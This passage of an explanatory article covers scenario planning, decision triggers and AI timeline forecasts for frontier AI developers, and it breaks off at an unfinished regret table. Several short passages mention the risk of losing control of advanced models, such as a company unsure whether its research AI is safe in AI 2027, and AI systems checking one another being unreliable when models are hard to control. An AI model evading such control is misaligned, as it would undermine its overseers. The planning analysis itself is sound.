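# Scenario planning and decision triggers for frontier AI developers

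## Forecasts, scenarios and decision triggers

Scenario planning is a way to plan when no one can predict the future with much confidence. An organisation describes several plausible futures and checks how its plans would fare in each, instead of relying on a single forecast. The research group Convergence Analysis recommends this approach for AI governance and treats it as a family of methods for evaluating strategies across several futures. Organisations usually combine it with decision triggers. A trigger is a reading chosen in advance, together with the action the organisation will take if that reading occurs, so that it can debate its response before it is under pressure.

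Herman Kahn developed scenario planning in the 1950s at RAND, an American defence research institute, to think through how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Pierre Wack brought it into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, and Shell's handling of the 1973 oil shock made the technique famous. Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. They have a similar planning problem because they must decide how to build and release systems whose abilities they cannot predict far ahead.

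### The vocabulary

Most of the terms are easier to follow with an example from an ordinary business. A firm delivers heating oil to 20,000 homes and has to decide whether to replace its ageing tankers.

A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, or when, with a probability or a central estimate. The firm might forecast that it will most likely deliver 30 million litres next winter. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, follows the psychologist Philip Tetlock in saying that a usable forecast needs an objective measure and a deadline. "Demand may soon weaken" has neither, so nobody can show it to be wrong.

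A *scenario* is a coherent account of one way the future could go, used to test decisions. In one scenario, the government bans new oil boilers, heat-pump installers cut their prices, and half the firm's customers leave within six years. The directors can learn from this scenario even if they think it unlikely. A *scenario set* is a small group of scenarios chosen to differ on whatever matters most to the decision. For the decision about the tankers, the set might include the ban, a slow drift away from oil without a ban, and a war that doubles the oil price. A *trajectory* is a path over time. The firm might track the litres it sells each winter, which may hold level, decline gradually or collapse. In AI, the trajectory is that of capability, which may stall, grow steadily or accelerate.

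*Deep uncertainty* means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the model that would produce them. The sales director puts the chance of the boiler ban at 10%, the finance director says 60%, and neither can name evidence that would settle the disagreement. In a close parallel from AI, Harford quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of catastrophe "not unreasonable", then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

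The firm can still track a *signpost*, an observable quantity that shows which scenario is unfolding or whether a plan still holds, such as the share of customers who cancel their annual boiler service. A *trigger* is a value of that signpost tied to a decision. For example, if more than 8% cancel in one year, the firm orders no more tankers and starts training heat-pump fitters. *Lead time* is the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it work. If training the fitters takes eighteen months and the customers will be gone in twelve, an 8% trigger is too high.

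One term specific to AI is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon can be much shorter at a higher success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the testing nonprofit METR put that model's horizon in December 2025 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%.

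### What a frontier developer has to decide

A frontier developer repeatedly has to decide whether to start a training run, whether to use the finished model internally, whether to release it, whether to restrict who may use it or for what, and whether to stop. Some of these decisions are much easier to reverse than others.

A company can halt a training run on any day and lose only money and computing time. Once the run has finished, the trained model is a file that someone can steal, and deleting the original would not remove a stolen copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project research group, that China could probably steal the training recipe for a highly capable AI researcher, and maybe the weights too (the numbers that make up the trained model).

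A company can only partly undo internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. It can cut off its staff's access overnight, but the research that the model has already sped up stays done and may go straight into the next model. Outsiders may not know about any of this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a recent speed-up at Anthropic that came from unreleased models, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026.

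A company can reverse a release more easily if it serves the model from its own computers. It can then switch the model off, although it can't undo an attack that a user has already carried out. Once it publishes the weights for download, it can never get them back. A company that restricts access at first can easily open it later, but if it starts with open access and restricts it later, users keep whatever they learned in the meantime. A company can also lift a stop, but a rival may have pulled ahead by then, and the company may not recover its old position.

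Publishing a model's weights is therefore the clearest example of an irreversible decision, and creating a model worth stealing is nearly as clear. Using a model internally for AI research is harder to classify, because how much of it a company can reverse depends on how fast the work compounds. That speed depends on the trajectory of AI progress, which forecasters disagree about.

### Where the forecasts stand, and how they moved

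The AI Futures Project publicly revises its dates every few months, which makes it useful for tracking how forecasts change. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research by 2027. This was somewhat faster than the team's own median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, gave 2028 as lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI systems start improving AI very quickly. Other members had later medians, and the piece suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

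In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following *The Guardian*, reported that the group had moved its date for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. Part of that shift was real, and Kokotajlo himself said that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. But the reported shift also came partly from comparing a scenario's date with a median forecast, which is a different kind of figure.

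The forecast dates then began to move earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), published in April, brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave two main reasons. Time horizons were growing faster than it had assumed, and Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The second reason is a change of judgement about what the measurements mean. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, moved Kokotajlo's median to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030, and put Brendan Halstead's at January 2029.

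The largest jump came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from this that AI had caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the probability of that happening by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model run. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously estimated a 50% chance of one before 2029.

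There are several reasons to be cautious about the new date. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which leaves out much of what researchers do. The forecasters published in a hurry, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not establish why their model's forecast had been wrong. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi argues that they moved their forecast in the right direction but too far. He gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

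Other forecasters give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review written early in the year, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do most human work) in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Estimates from all three kinds of source had been getting earlier. All of these figures predate METR's November findings.

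| Forecaster | Milestone | Central estimate | Previous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 2164 |
| Prediction markets and computing-power models, early 2026 | AGI | 2030s | – |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | Mid-2030 |
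| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Before 2029 (Kokotajlo only) |

### Disagreement over words and over facts

Much of the spread in the table comes from differences in milestones and question wording, not from disagreement about AI. An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as ability, and in the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, its median forecast is 69 years later than the one for machines that outperform humans at every task. Even under a single definition, different framings of the same question shifted answers by ten to fifteen years. A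 developer can remove this part of the disagreement by stating exactly which milestone it means.

The remaining disagreement is harder to resolve. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead share a definition and a model, but their August medians are still more than two years apart. Their ranges differ even more, with Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th percentile range for an automated coder running from January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. On the AI Futures Project blog, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors guessed that the biggest disagreement beyond the model's explicit settings was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents leads.

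Changing one input to their simplest model, even to another defensible value, can move its forecast for an automated coder by months or years. The model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a software engineer, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant pace. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings. That is 21 months from August 2026, so May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's own staff suggest a doubling time nearer 3.6 months, and this change alone brings the date forward to November 2027. Keeping the five-month doubling time but starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound on the strength of a METR study, pushes the date back to spring 2030.

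More discussion doesn't reliably close such gaps. Convergence Analysis cites a tournament on existential risks in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed about the risk from AI. This is deep uncertainty in the strict sense, and a developer can't wait for it to end before deciding on its next training run.

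### Why one date is a weak basis

A single forecast date hides the chance that AGI arrives much earlier or later. One Useful Thing, a newsletter, noted in 2024 that the survey with an average date of 2047 for AGI also gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2027. A company that planned for 2047 would have followed the experts' average but ignored a 10% chance of being two decades late. The newsletter also called it odd that organisations prepare for recessions, elections and natural disasters but rarely for several paths of AI progress.

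Forecasts can also change faster than a developer can respond. Suppose a security upgrade takes two years. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone was late 2029, so a developer relying on it could have planned to start the upgrade in late 2027. By August, his median had moved to November 2027, too soon to finish the upgrade even if the developer started immediately.

The most awkward problem is that the forecasts already assume how fast development will go, which is what the developer is trying to decide. The August dates assume it goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a developer can't use either set to estimate what slowing down would achieve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, separates ordinary forecasting questions (will a party win the election?) from conditional ones (if it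 wins, how does the chance of a stock-market crash change?). He reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but whether they can answer conditional ones is still unsettled. Decision-makers need conditional forecasts because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing that an event has a 20% chance does little to show whether a given action would change that figure.

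Forecasts are still useful. According to the RAND review, growth in computing power does have real predictive value, and when a plan works in some scenarios and fails in others, planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely. But a plan must also work if progress is faster or slower than forecast. Zvi rejects both plans that assume more time than 2027 allows and plans that rely on the 2027 date with no fallback if progress takes longer.

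Sarma and colleagues propose using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, then setting triggers for a rethink. Their examples include AI systems finishing multi-week software projects on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research. A developer's equivalent would be a *tripwire*, which is a trigger tied to a dangerous model capability, or a threshold that determines whether a model is released. It is unclear whether developers can set these points using several trajectories at once, measure them early enough to act, and keep to them when a rival does not. The evidence comes from companies' published policies and from the pauses, delays and restricted releases of 2025 and 2026.

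## How a scenario set is built

A developer cannot write out and test every possible path of AI progress, so it has to choose a few to plan for. Companies usually choose in a workshop, using a method called *intuitive logics* that grew out of Wack's work at Shell. Peter Schwartz and Kees van der Heijden, who both later ran scenario work at Shell, and the business academic Paul Schoemaker wrote well-known guides to the method. The guides differ in detail but follow much the same steps.

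### The workshop method

The heating-oil firm's directors start with the decision they face, whether to replace the tankers, and then choose how far ahead to look. They choose twelve years because a new tanker lasts about that long. If they had started with "the future of home heating", they could have written many scenarios without knowing which ones mattered.

Next they list driving forces, meaning anything that could change the right answer: the law on oil boilers, the oil price, the cost of heat pumps, the age of customers' boilers, the interest rate on the tanker loan. They rank each force by its impact on the decision and by how uncertain it is. The interest rate matters little, so they drop it. The age of the boilers matters a lot but is predictable, since the firm's service records show how many will wear out and when. Wack called such forces "predetermined elements", and they go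 into every story unchanged.

That leaves the important forces that nobody can predict. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes how workshops often combine the two most uncertain forces into four themes. The firm picks the price of heat pumps and the law.

| | Heat pumps halve in price | Heat pumps stay expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Government bans new oil boilers** | Customers leave quickly | Customers keep old boilers going until they break |
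| **No ban** | Customers drift away over a decade | Business carries on much as now |

Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. To turn each corner of this table into a scenario, the directors therefore have to write down how it comes about, including dates and who does what.

The directors also find contradictions by writing the stories. A ban would bring heat-pump makers large orders, which usually lower prices, so the top-right story needs a reason why prices stay high, which might be a shortage of compressors. If the directors can't find a believable reason, they drop that corner or choose a different axis. Schoemaker's version of the check also covers whether the main players would tolerate the outcome. A government with thousands of pensioners in unheated homes would probably soften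 its ban, so a story in which it leaves the ban unchanged for ten years fails, even though no two facts in the story conflict.

Abdelwahed and colleagues list the criteria that planners use to judge finished scenarios. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision, and challenging, meaning that it contradicts what the organisation expects. A scenario is plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely. The set should also be differentiated. Three scenarios in which oil sales fall by 10%, 20% and 30% would not meet this criterion, because only the numbers differ.

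The same paper works through a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise. Its two drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether the Middle East stays at peace. In one corner of the grid, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the united cartel imposes an embargo. In the opposite corner, the cartel splits, the peace holds and growth continues. The example leaves out the other two corners as less useful. One of them, a united cartel in a peaceful region, was close to what Shell's "surprise-free" projection already assumed. (The example is only an illustration, since Shell's real scenarios dealt with producer revenues and oil supply.) It also shows that the order of events can create a contradiction. A united cartel can impose an embargo and later split, but the embargo can't plausibly stay in force after the split. Because the embargo isn't on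 either axis, people will only catch this mistake if they read the story through.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) applies this format to AI, using trends in AI and in talent to set out four futures for 2030. The format is quick, and managers tend to remember stories they wrote themselves. Its weakness is that it allows only two axes. For a frontier developer, the pace of progress, the position of rivals, the flow of money, the behaviour of governments and the difficulty of controlling the models are all important and uncertain. A workshop that picks two of these has to ignore the rest or assume how they will turn out.

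### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis handles more factors. The team lists the possible states of each factor, combines them in every possible way, and then removes the combinations that contain an incompatible pair. A developer might start with this small grid:

| Factor | Possible states |
|---|---|
| AI progress | Stalls, steady, fast |
| Main rival | Behind, level, ahead |
| Funding | Plentiful, scarce |

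The grid gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The team compares the states two at a time, which takes 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 comparisons, so it doesn't have to judge each combination as a whole. Suppose it rejects fast progress with scarce funding, because frontier training runs cost too much. This removes three combinations, one for each position of the rival. Suppose it also decides that nobody can stay clearly in front during a stall, because the followers have time to catch up. It then rejects a stall with the rival behind and a stall with the rival ahead, which removes two combinations each. These rejections don't overlap, so 18 − 3 − 2 − 2 = 11 combinations remain.

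The team also keeps the pair that combines stalled progress with plentiful funding, which it might otherwise have rejected. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, expressly allows for progress to hit technical limits while investment stays high. The main attraction of the method is that every deletion is a written claim about the world that an outsider can challenge.

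Checking pairs doesn't reduce the work for a grid this small, because there are more pairs than combinations, but it does for larger grids. Nine yes/no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations but only 36 pairs of factors. Each pair of factors has four pairs of states, so the team makes 144 judgements. Each pair of states it rejects rules out a quarter of the grid, or 128 combinations. Even larger grids need a computer. In a study of the risks from advanced AI, Kilian and colleagues used 14 factors with 47 states between them, which gives more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts about each factor and used software to find four clusters in the answers. This produces a manageable number of scenarios, but they depend on expert forecasts, which planners use scenarios to avoid relying on.

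### Cross-impact analysis

A morphological grid treats each pair as either possible or impossible. Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, also covers the cases in between, where one event makes another more or less likely. Experts first give each event a probability, then estimate how that probability would change if each of the other events happened.

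The heating-oil firm's advisers put the chance of a boiler ban at 40% and the chance that heat pumps halve in price at 30%. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. But the advisers also think a ban would raise the chance of cheap heat pumps to 60%, which makes the chance of both 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. That leaves a 16% chance of a ban without cheap heat pumps, a 6% chance of cheap heat pumps without a ban, and a 54% chance of neither. The top-left story in the firm's table therefore deserves more attention than the separate probabilities suggest.

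The arithmetic can also expose inconsistent estimates. If the advisers had said 80% instead of 60%, the chance of both events would be 32%, which is higher than the 30% they originally gave to cheap heat pumps, so one of their numbers would have to change. With many events, analysts use a computer to simulate the events in random order thousands of times, adjusting the remaining probabilities after each one, and count which combinations come up most often.

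A later variant, cross-impact balance, uses scores in place of probabilities. Suppose fast AI progress scores +3 for plentiful funding and −3 for scarce funding, while a rival being ahead scores −1 for plentiful funding and +1 for scarce funding, because some investors will switch to the rival. Plentiful funding then totals +2 and scarce funding −2, so a combination with fast progress and a rival ahead passes on this factor only if funding is plentiful. The analyst repeats the sum for every factor and keeps the combinations in which each factor is in the state with the highest total.

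The choice of method depends on the problem and on who will use the result. A workshop suits a management team that faces two dominant uncertainties and has to act on the scenarios itself. Morphological analysis is better when more factors matter or when outsiders will want to see why a future was left out. Cross-impact analysis suits factors that strongly affect one another, if experts can answer conditional questions about them. Even nine events require 72 conditional estimates, and it isn't clear that AI forecasters can give good ones, so cross-impact analysis is currently the hardest of the methods to justify for AI.

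Both grid methods also return an end state without the sequence of events that leads to it, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out. Their own program, Polyscene, generates these sequences from a list of possible events and the rules that govern them. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowing up to five events, it produced eight narratives. Across these, five of the 15 country pairs went to war, including all three that actually did by January 2026. In a second case, on shipping, it found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the production stops of January 2024. The results are encouraging, though the designers knew how those years had turned out when they built the program. Its more practical advantage is that an analyst can rerun it when conditions change, whereas few companies can repeat a workshop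 every few months.

### Three public sets on AI

Three public bodies and think tanks have built scenario sets on AI to about 2030, using quite different numbers of factors.

| Set | Factors | Possible combinations | Published scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | 9 yes/no factors | 512 | 5, with two endings each |
| UK government, built in 2023 | 5 axes with two extremes | 32 | 5 |
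| UK government, June 2026 | 6 five-point scales | 15,625 | 5 |
| OECD, February 2026 | Pace of progress | 4 | 4, with two variants each |

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios on two axes. Progress is either fast or gradual, and development is either centralised under one dominant actor or spread across several. There are five scenarios rather than the four that two axes would give because the think tank built them from a longer list of factors. It began with 25 and cut them to nine, keeping those that were as independent of one another as possible. The nine include whether AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is at least a year ahead, and whether a binding international agreement exists. The team listed every combination, discarded many of them, and grouped the rest into ten main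 narratives. Some of these shared their early years, so the team gave them a common opening and split them at a distinctive event.

The team therefore seems to have added the two axes afterwards to help readers. A Centre for Future Generations summary of the scenarios says that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate. Speed varies along a continuum, with the largest training runs initially growing 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau scenario, 3-fold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in both Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Take-off. Diplomacy and Arms Race differ mainly in what governments do, which neither axis measures.

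Plateau shows how a split works. AI progress has been slowing, and in 2027 the leading company bets on a final training run with five times more computing power than any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and society gets a few quiet years to absorb the technology. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival publishes the weights of a similar model, and by December outsiders have removed its safeguards and started a wave of automated hacking. A developer could watch for the result of such a run, so the split is more useful than a general label such as "gradual".

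The team's reasons for discarding combinations vary in quality. It ruled out an escalating US–China AI race without automated AI research because it judged the combination inconsistent, arguing that governments would not make AI a security priority without the gains from such research. That argument is debatable. It also dropped the futures in which anyone can download a powerful model and nobody does great harm with it. The Centre for Future Generations did this because it thought policymakers would learn more from stories about misuse, not because it considered these futures improbable. (The notation beside this explanation marks the opposite pair.) A reader who treated the ten endings as a fair sample of possible futures would therefore overestimate misuse.

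*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, updates a set of scenarios that the office built in 2023 with more than 70 experts. In the original, five axes with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks cut these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the update, the office separated job losses from adoption, which made six factors: capability, access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It scores each factor from 1 to 5 and groups the scenarios by trajectory. Progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one.

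The two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 for capability. Security scores 4 in Slow Burn, where defences mostly keep up with attackers, but only 2 in Open Frontier, where open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones and attackers outpace defenders. Slower progress at the frontier can coincide with more danger because dangerous abilities spread even after they stop growing quickly.

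The office also left out any action by the British government so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios, which they couldn't do if the scenarios already included those policies.

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has the simplest set. It varies only the pace of progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. By 2030, AI systems can do tasks that take people hours if progress stalls, hours or days if it slows, and about a month if it continues. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. Each scenario has two variants in which some abilities lag or lead, such as a "forgetful" AI that is strong in most respects but poor at learning and memory. The set is easy to use because it varies only one thing, but a developer can't use it to see what changes when someone else is ahead.

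The scenario set from Hobbs and colleagues is also dated. It uses evidence up to October 2025, and its stall scenario has progress levelling off soon after. It also cites a trend in which 50% time horizons double every seven months. The Government Office for Science, writing eight months later, reports a rise on METR's measure from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase, or one doubling roughly every three months. Even the office's lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. A developer that borrows a public set should therefore check the date of its evidence and move the start of the stall scenario to the present.

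### Why planners refuse to attach probabilities

None of these sets includes likelihoods for its scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations considered including them but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it instead of comparing odds. Hobbs and colleagues cite uncertainty, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of AI progress. The Government Office for Science treated likelihoods as outside its scope.

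Assigning probabilities to scenarios also raises technical problems. Probabilities for a set of outcomes add up to 100% only if exactly one of them can happen. The British scenarios aren't exclusive, because the office expects the real future to contain elements of each, or to pass from one into another. Adding detail also lowers a scenario's probability. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A scenario with only three such steps has a 51% chance, so the difference mostly reflects how detailed each scenario is.

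These are good reasons not to give a story a probability, but they don't apply to broad trajectories. If a developer defines "stalls", "steady" and "fast" so that they cover every case without overlapping, it can reasonably give each a probability. It will eventually need to, because a safeguard that helps only if progress is fast costs the same whether or not progress is fast. If planners refuse to give any probabilities, somebody else will have to judge how likely each trajectory is, and may do so without stating it.

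### One detailed story instead of several

Unlike the public bodies, the AI Futures Project aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, in places month by month, with figures for its computing power, revenue and security. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

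AI 2027 argues that claims about the future are usually too vague to be very useful. Writing a complete scenario made its team notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. Concrete predictions also let others judge years later who was right. AI 2027 cites a 2021 scenario by one team member, which got many things wrong but anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. It compares scenario writing to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, which is worth attempting even though nobody expects to get it right.

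The detail does help with decisions. In the story, AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026, but the company's security can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups. If China steals the model, it could speed up its own research by nearly as much. A security chief can check their own company's defences against that passage much more easily than against a general statement such as "progress continues".

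The objection is that one vivid story pushes the others out of mind and tends to feel likelier than it is. AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the developers slow down. Its authors call it "one of many possible futures" and offered prizes for alternatives. But both endings start from roughly the same premises, so a company that prepared for both would still have no plan for a stall. Readers also fixed on the date, and in November 2025 the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, not their median. The note shows that people misread the story, but not that anyone planned worse because of it.

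The AI Futures Project's next long scenario, *AI 2040*, has a different purpose. Subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, it recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040, which its writers think is plausible enough to aim for. Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, calls it "a wish list" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario again works through the details step by step, because a plan can sound fine in outline and still fail at a particular step. Semafor reports criticism from people who want faster AI development, but they object to the premise that superintelligence would destroy humanity, not to the use of a story. Kokotajlo also discusses the most likely alternatives, good and disastrous, in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, summarised in Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

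A developer can't use Plan A as its only planning scenario, since the outcome depends on two governments it doesn't control, but it can copy Plan A's level of detail. A good way to build a scenario set is to choose which futures to cover with a grid, then describe each one in a concrete, dated story. The Centre for Future Generations did roughly this when it wrote up its scenarios year by year.

### A four-scenario set for a developer

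Suppose a developer at or near the frontier has to decide which models to train, use internally and release, and which safeguards to start building now. It sets the horizon at the end of 2030, which leaves time for slow safeguards such as a two-year security upgrade. Following the British example, it leaves its own future choices out of the scenarios but includes its rivals' choices.

The small grid of progress, rivals and funding left 11 combinations. Funding can be dropped first, because it rarely changes what the developer has to decide about safety. That leaves seven combinations: one where progress stalls and rivals are level, three with steady progress, and three with fast progress.

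The rival's position matters much more when AI progress is fast. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's second-generation AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress, so a six-month lead is worth eighteen months of progress at the ordinary pace. The developer can therefore merge the three steady-progress versions into one and keep two fast versions, one with a rival ahead and one without, which leaves four scenarios in the set.

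| Scenario | AI progress to the end of 2030 | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Models are little better than in late 2026 | Catches up, as do open-weight models |
| Steady progress | An automated coder arrives around the start of 2030 | Within a few months either way |
| Fast progress | A superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027 | Level or behind |
| Fast progress with a rival ahead | The same, but the rival gets there first | Three to nine months ahead |

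The dates come from AI Futures Project forecasts. The steady case uses Lifland's August median, and the fast cases use the group's November expectation. The dates are meant to make the stories concrete, and the developer should change them when the evidence changes.

*Progress stalls.* In 2027 the developer finishes a much larger training run and gets a model barely better than the last. Its next attempt also brings little improvement. Investors may leave or keep funding it in the hope of a breakthrough. By 2029, anyone can download a model as capable as the best of 2026, so the developer's restrictions on its own models provide less and less protection.

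In the *steady progress* scenario, each new model improves on the last by a similar margin. By 2029, AI systems complete month-long projects, but people still choose the research and check the results. The developer's models could reach a dangerous level of ability without any release looking very different from the one before.

In the *fast progress* scenario, AI takes over most of the developer's research during 2027. The developer uses its best models internally for months before the public sees them, and each model helps build the next. The developer is level with or ahead of its rivals. It now has to make decisions in a week or two that used to take a quarter.

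*Fast progress with a rival ahead.* A competitor finds a better training method and has a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2027. It keeps the model to itself, so the developer has to infer the lead from signs such as sudden improvements in the rival's products. The developer reaches the same point about six months later. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, so this scenario is the same story from a trailing company's position.

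The set leaves out an international agreement, because a developer can't bring one about alone. The more serious omission is how hard it is to keep advanced models under control. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* sorts possible futures by that difficulty alone, into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases, and the Government Office for Science gives security a separate scale. Adding just an easy and a hard version of each scenario would turn four scenarios into eight, too many for most management teams to keep in mind. The developer can instead leave the difficulty of control open within each scenario and check every plan against both versions.

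## Testing a plan against every scenario

A developer with four scenarios can test a plan by following it through each one, date by date. At each date, the developer writes down what it would do, which safeguards would be working, and how rivals and governments would respond.

Suppose a developer plans to start a two-year security upgrade when a model first shows worrying abilities. In the steady scenario, this might happen in mid-2027, so the developer finishes the upgrade in mid-2029, before an automated coder arrives around the start of 2030. In the fast scenario, the first worrying results come in spring 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of that year, so the developer spends more than a year guarding it with the old security. The plan works only if the developer has about two years' warning, an assumption nobody had written down.

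The developer has to test the plan twice in each scenario, first with models that are easy to control and then with models that are hard to control. A plan that relies on AI systems to check one another's work may do well in the first test and badly in the second. Judging the plan on the worse result is safer, because an average would hide the difference.

### Scenario scrutiny

Some plans don't work in any plausible scenario, and identifying them before comparing plans saves time. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a test in which anyone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible scenario where the policy makes the world better. While writing, they keep asking what happens next, and whether each government or company has already done whatever best serves its interests. Unlike scenario planning, the test checks and improves a single plan.

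Vague goals tend to fail the test quickly. "Beat China in an AGI race" leaves out what the winner does with a one-year lead while China rushes to catch up. Other proposals are specific but don't address the main problem. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has an AI system that speeds up its research 50-fold, a rival two months behind, and no way of knowing whether the system is safe. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but it loses its lead if it stops. A law that makes developers liable for damage doesn't help it with that choice. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability could still be useful if the main danger is misuse, so the test also shows which scenario a proposal is meant for.

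The group used the test on its own work. It wanted a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder. While writing it, the group realised that each country would need to verify that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its current policy priorities to match.

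Showing that a plan works in one scenario doesn't prove much. The AI Futures Project compares this test to asking building firms for a blueprint with their bids, which weeds out unrealistic bids but doesn't show which firm to hire. A determined writer can also adjust a scenario until almost any proposal looks useful. The plan still has to be tested against the other scenarios.

### Regret

To compare several plans, the developer can score each one in each scenario and calculate its regret, the gap between its score and the best score that any plan achieves there:

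*regret of a plan in a scenario = best score of any plan in that scenario − score of this plan in that scenario*

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. It doesn't require any probabilities.

This example compares three plans for building safeguards. Plan A leaves them until later. Plan B builds the full set now. Plan C builds a base now and expands it when a trigger occurs. The invented scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, money and competitive position, with regret in brackets.

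| Plan | Stall | Steady | Fast | Fast, rival ahead | Largest regret |
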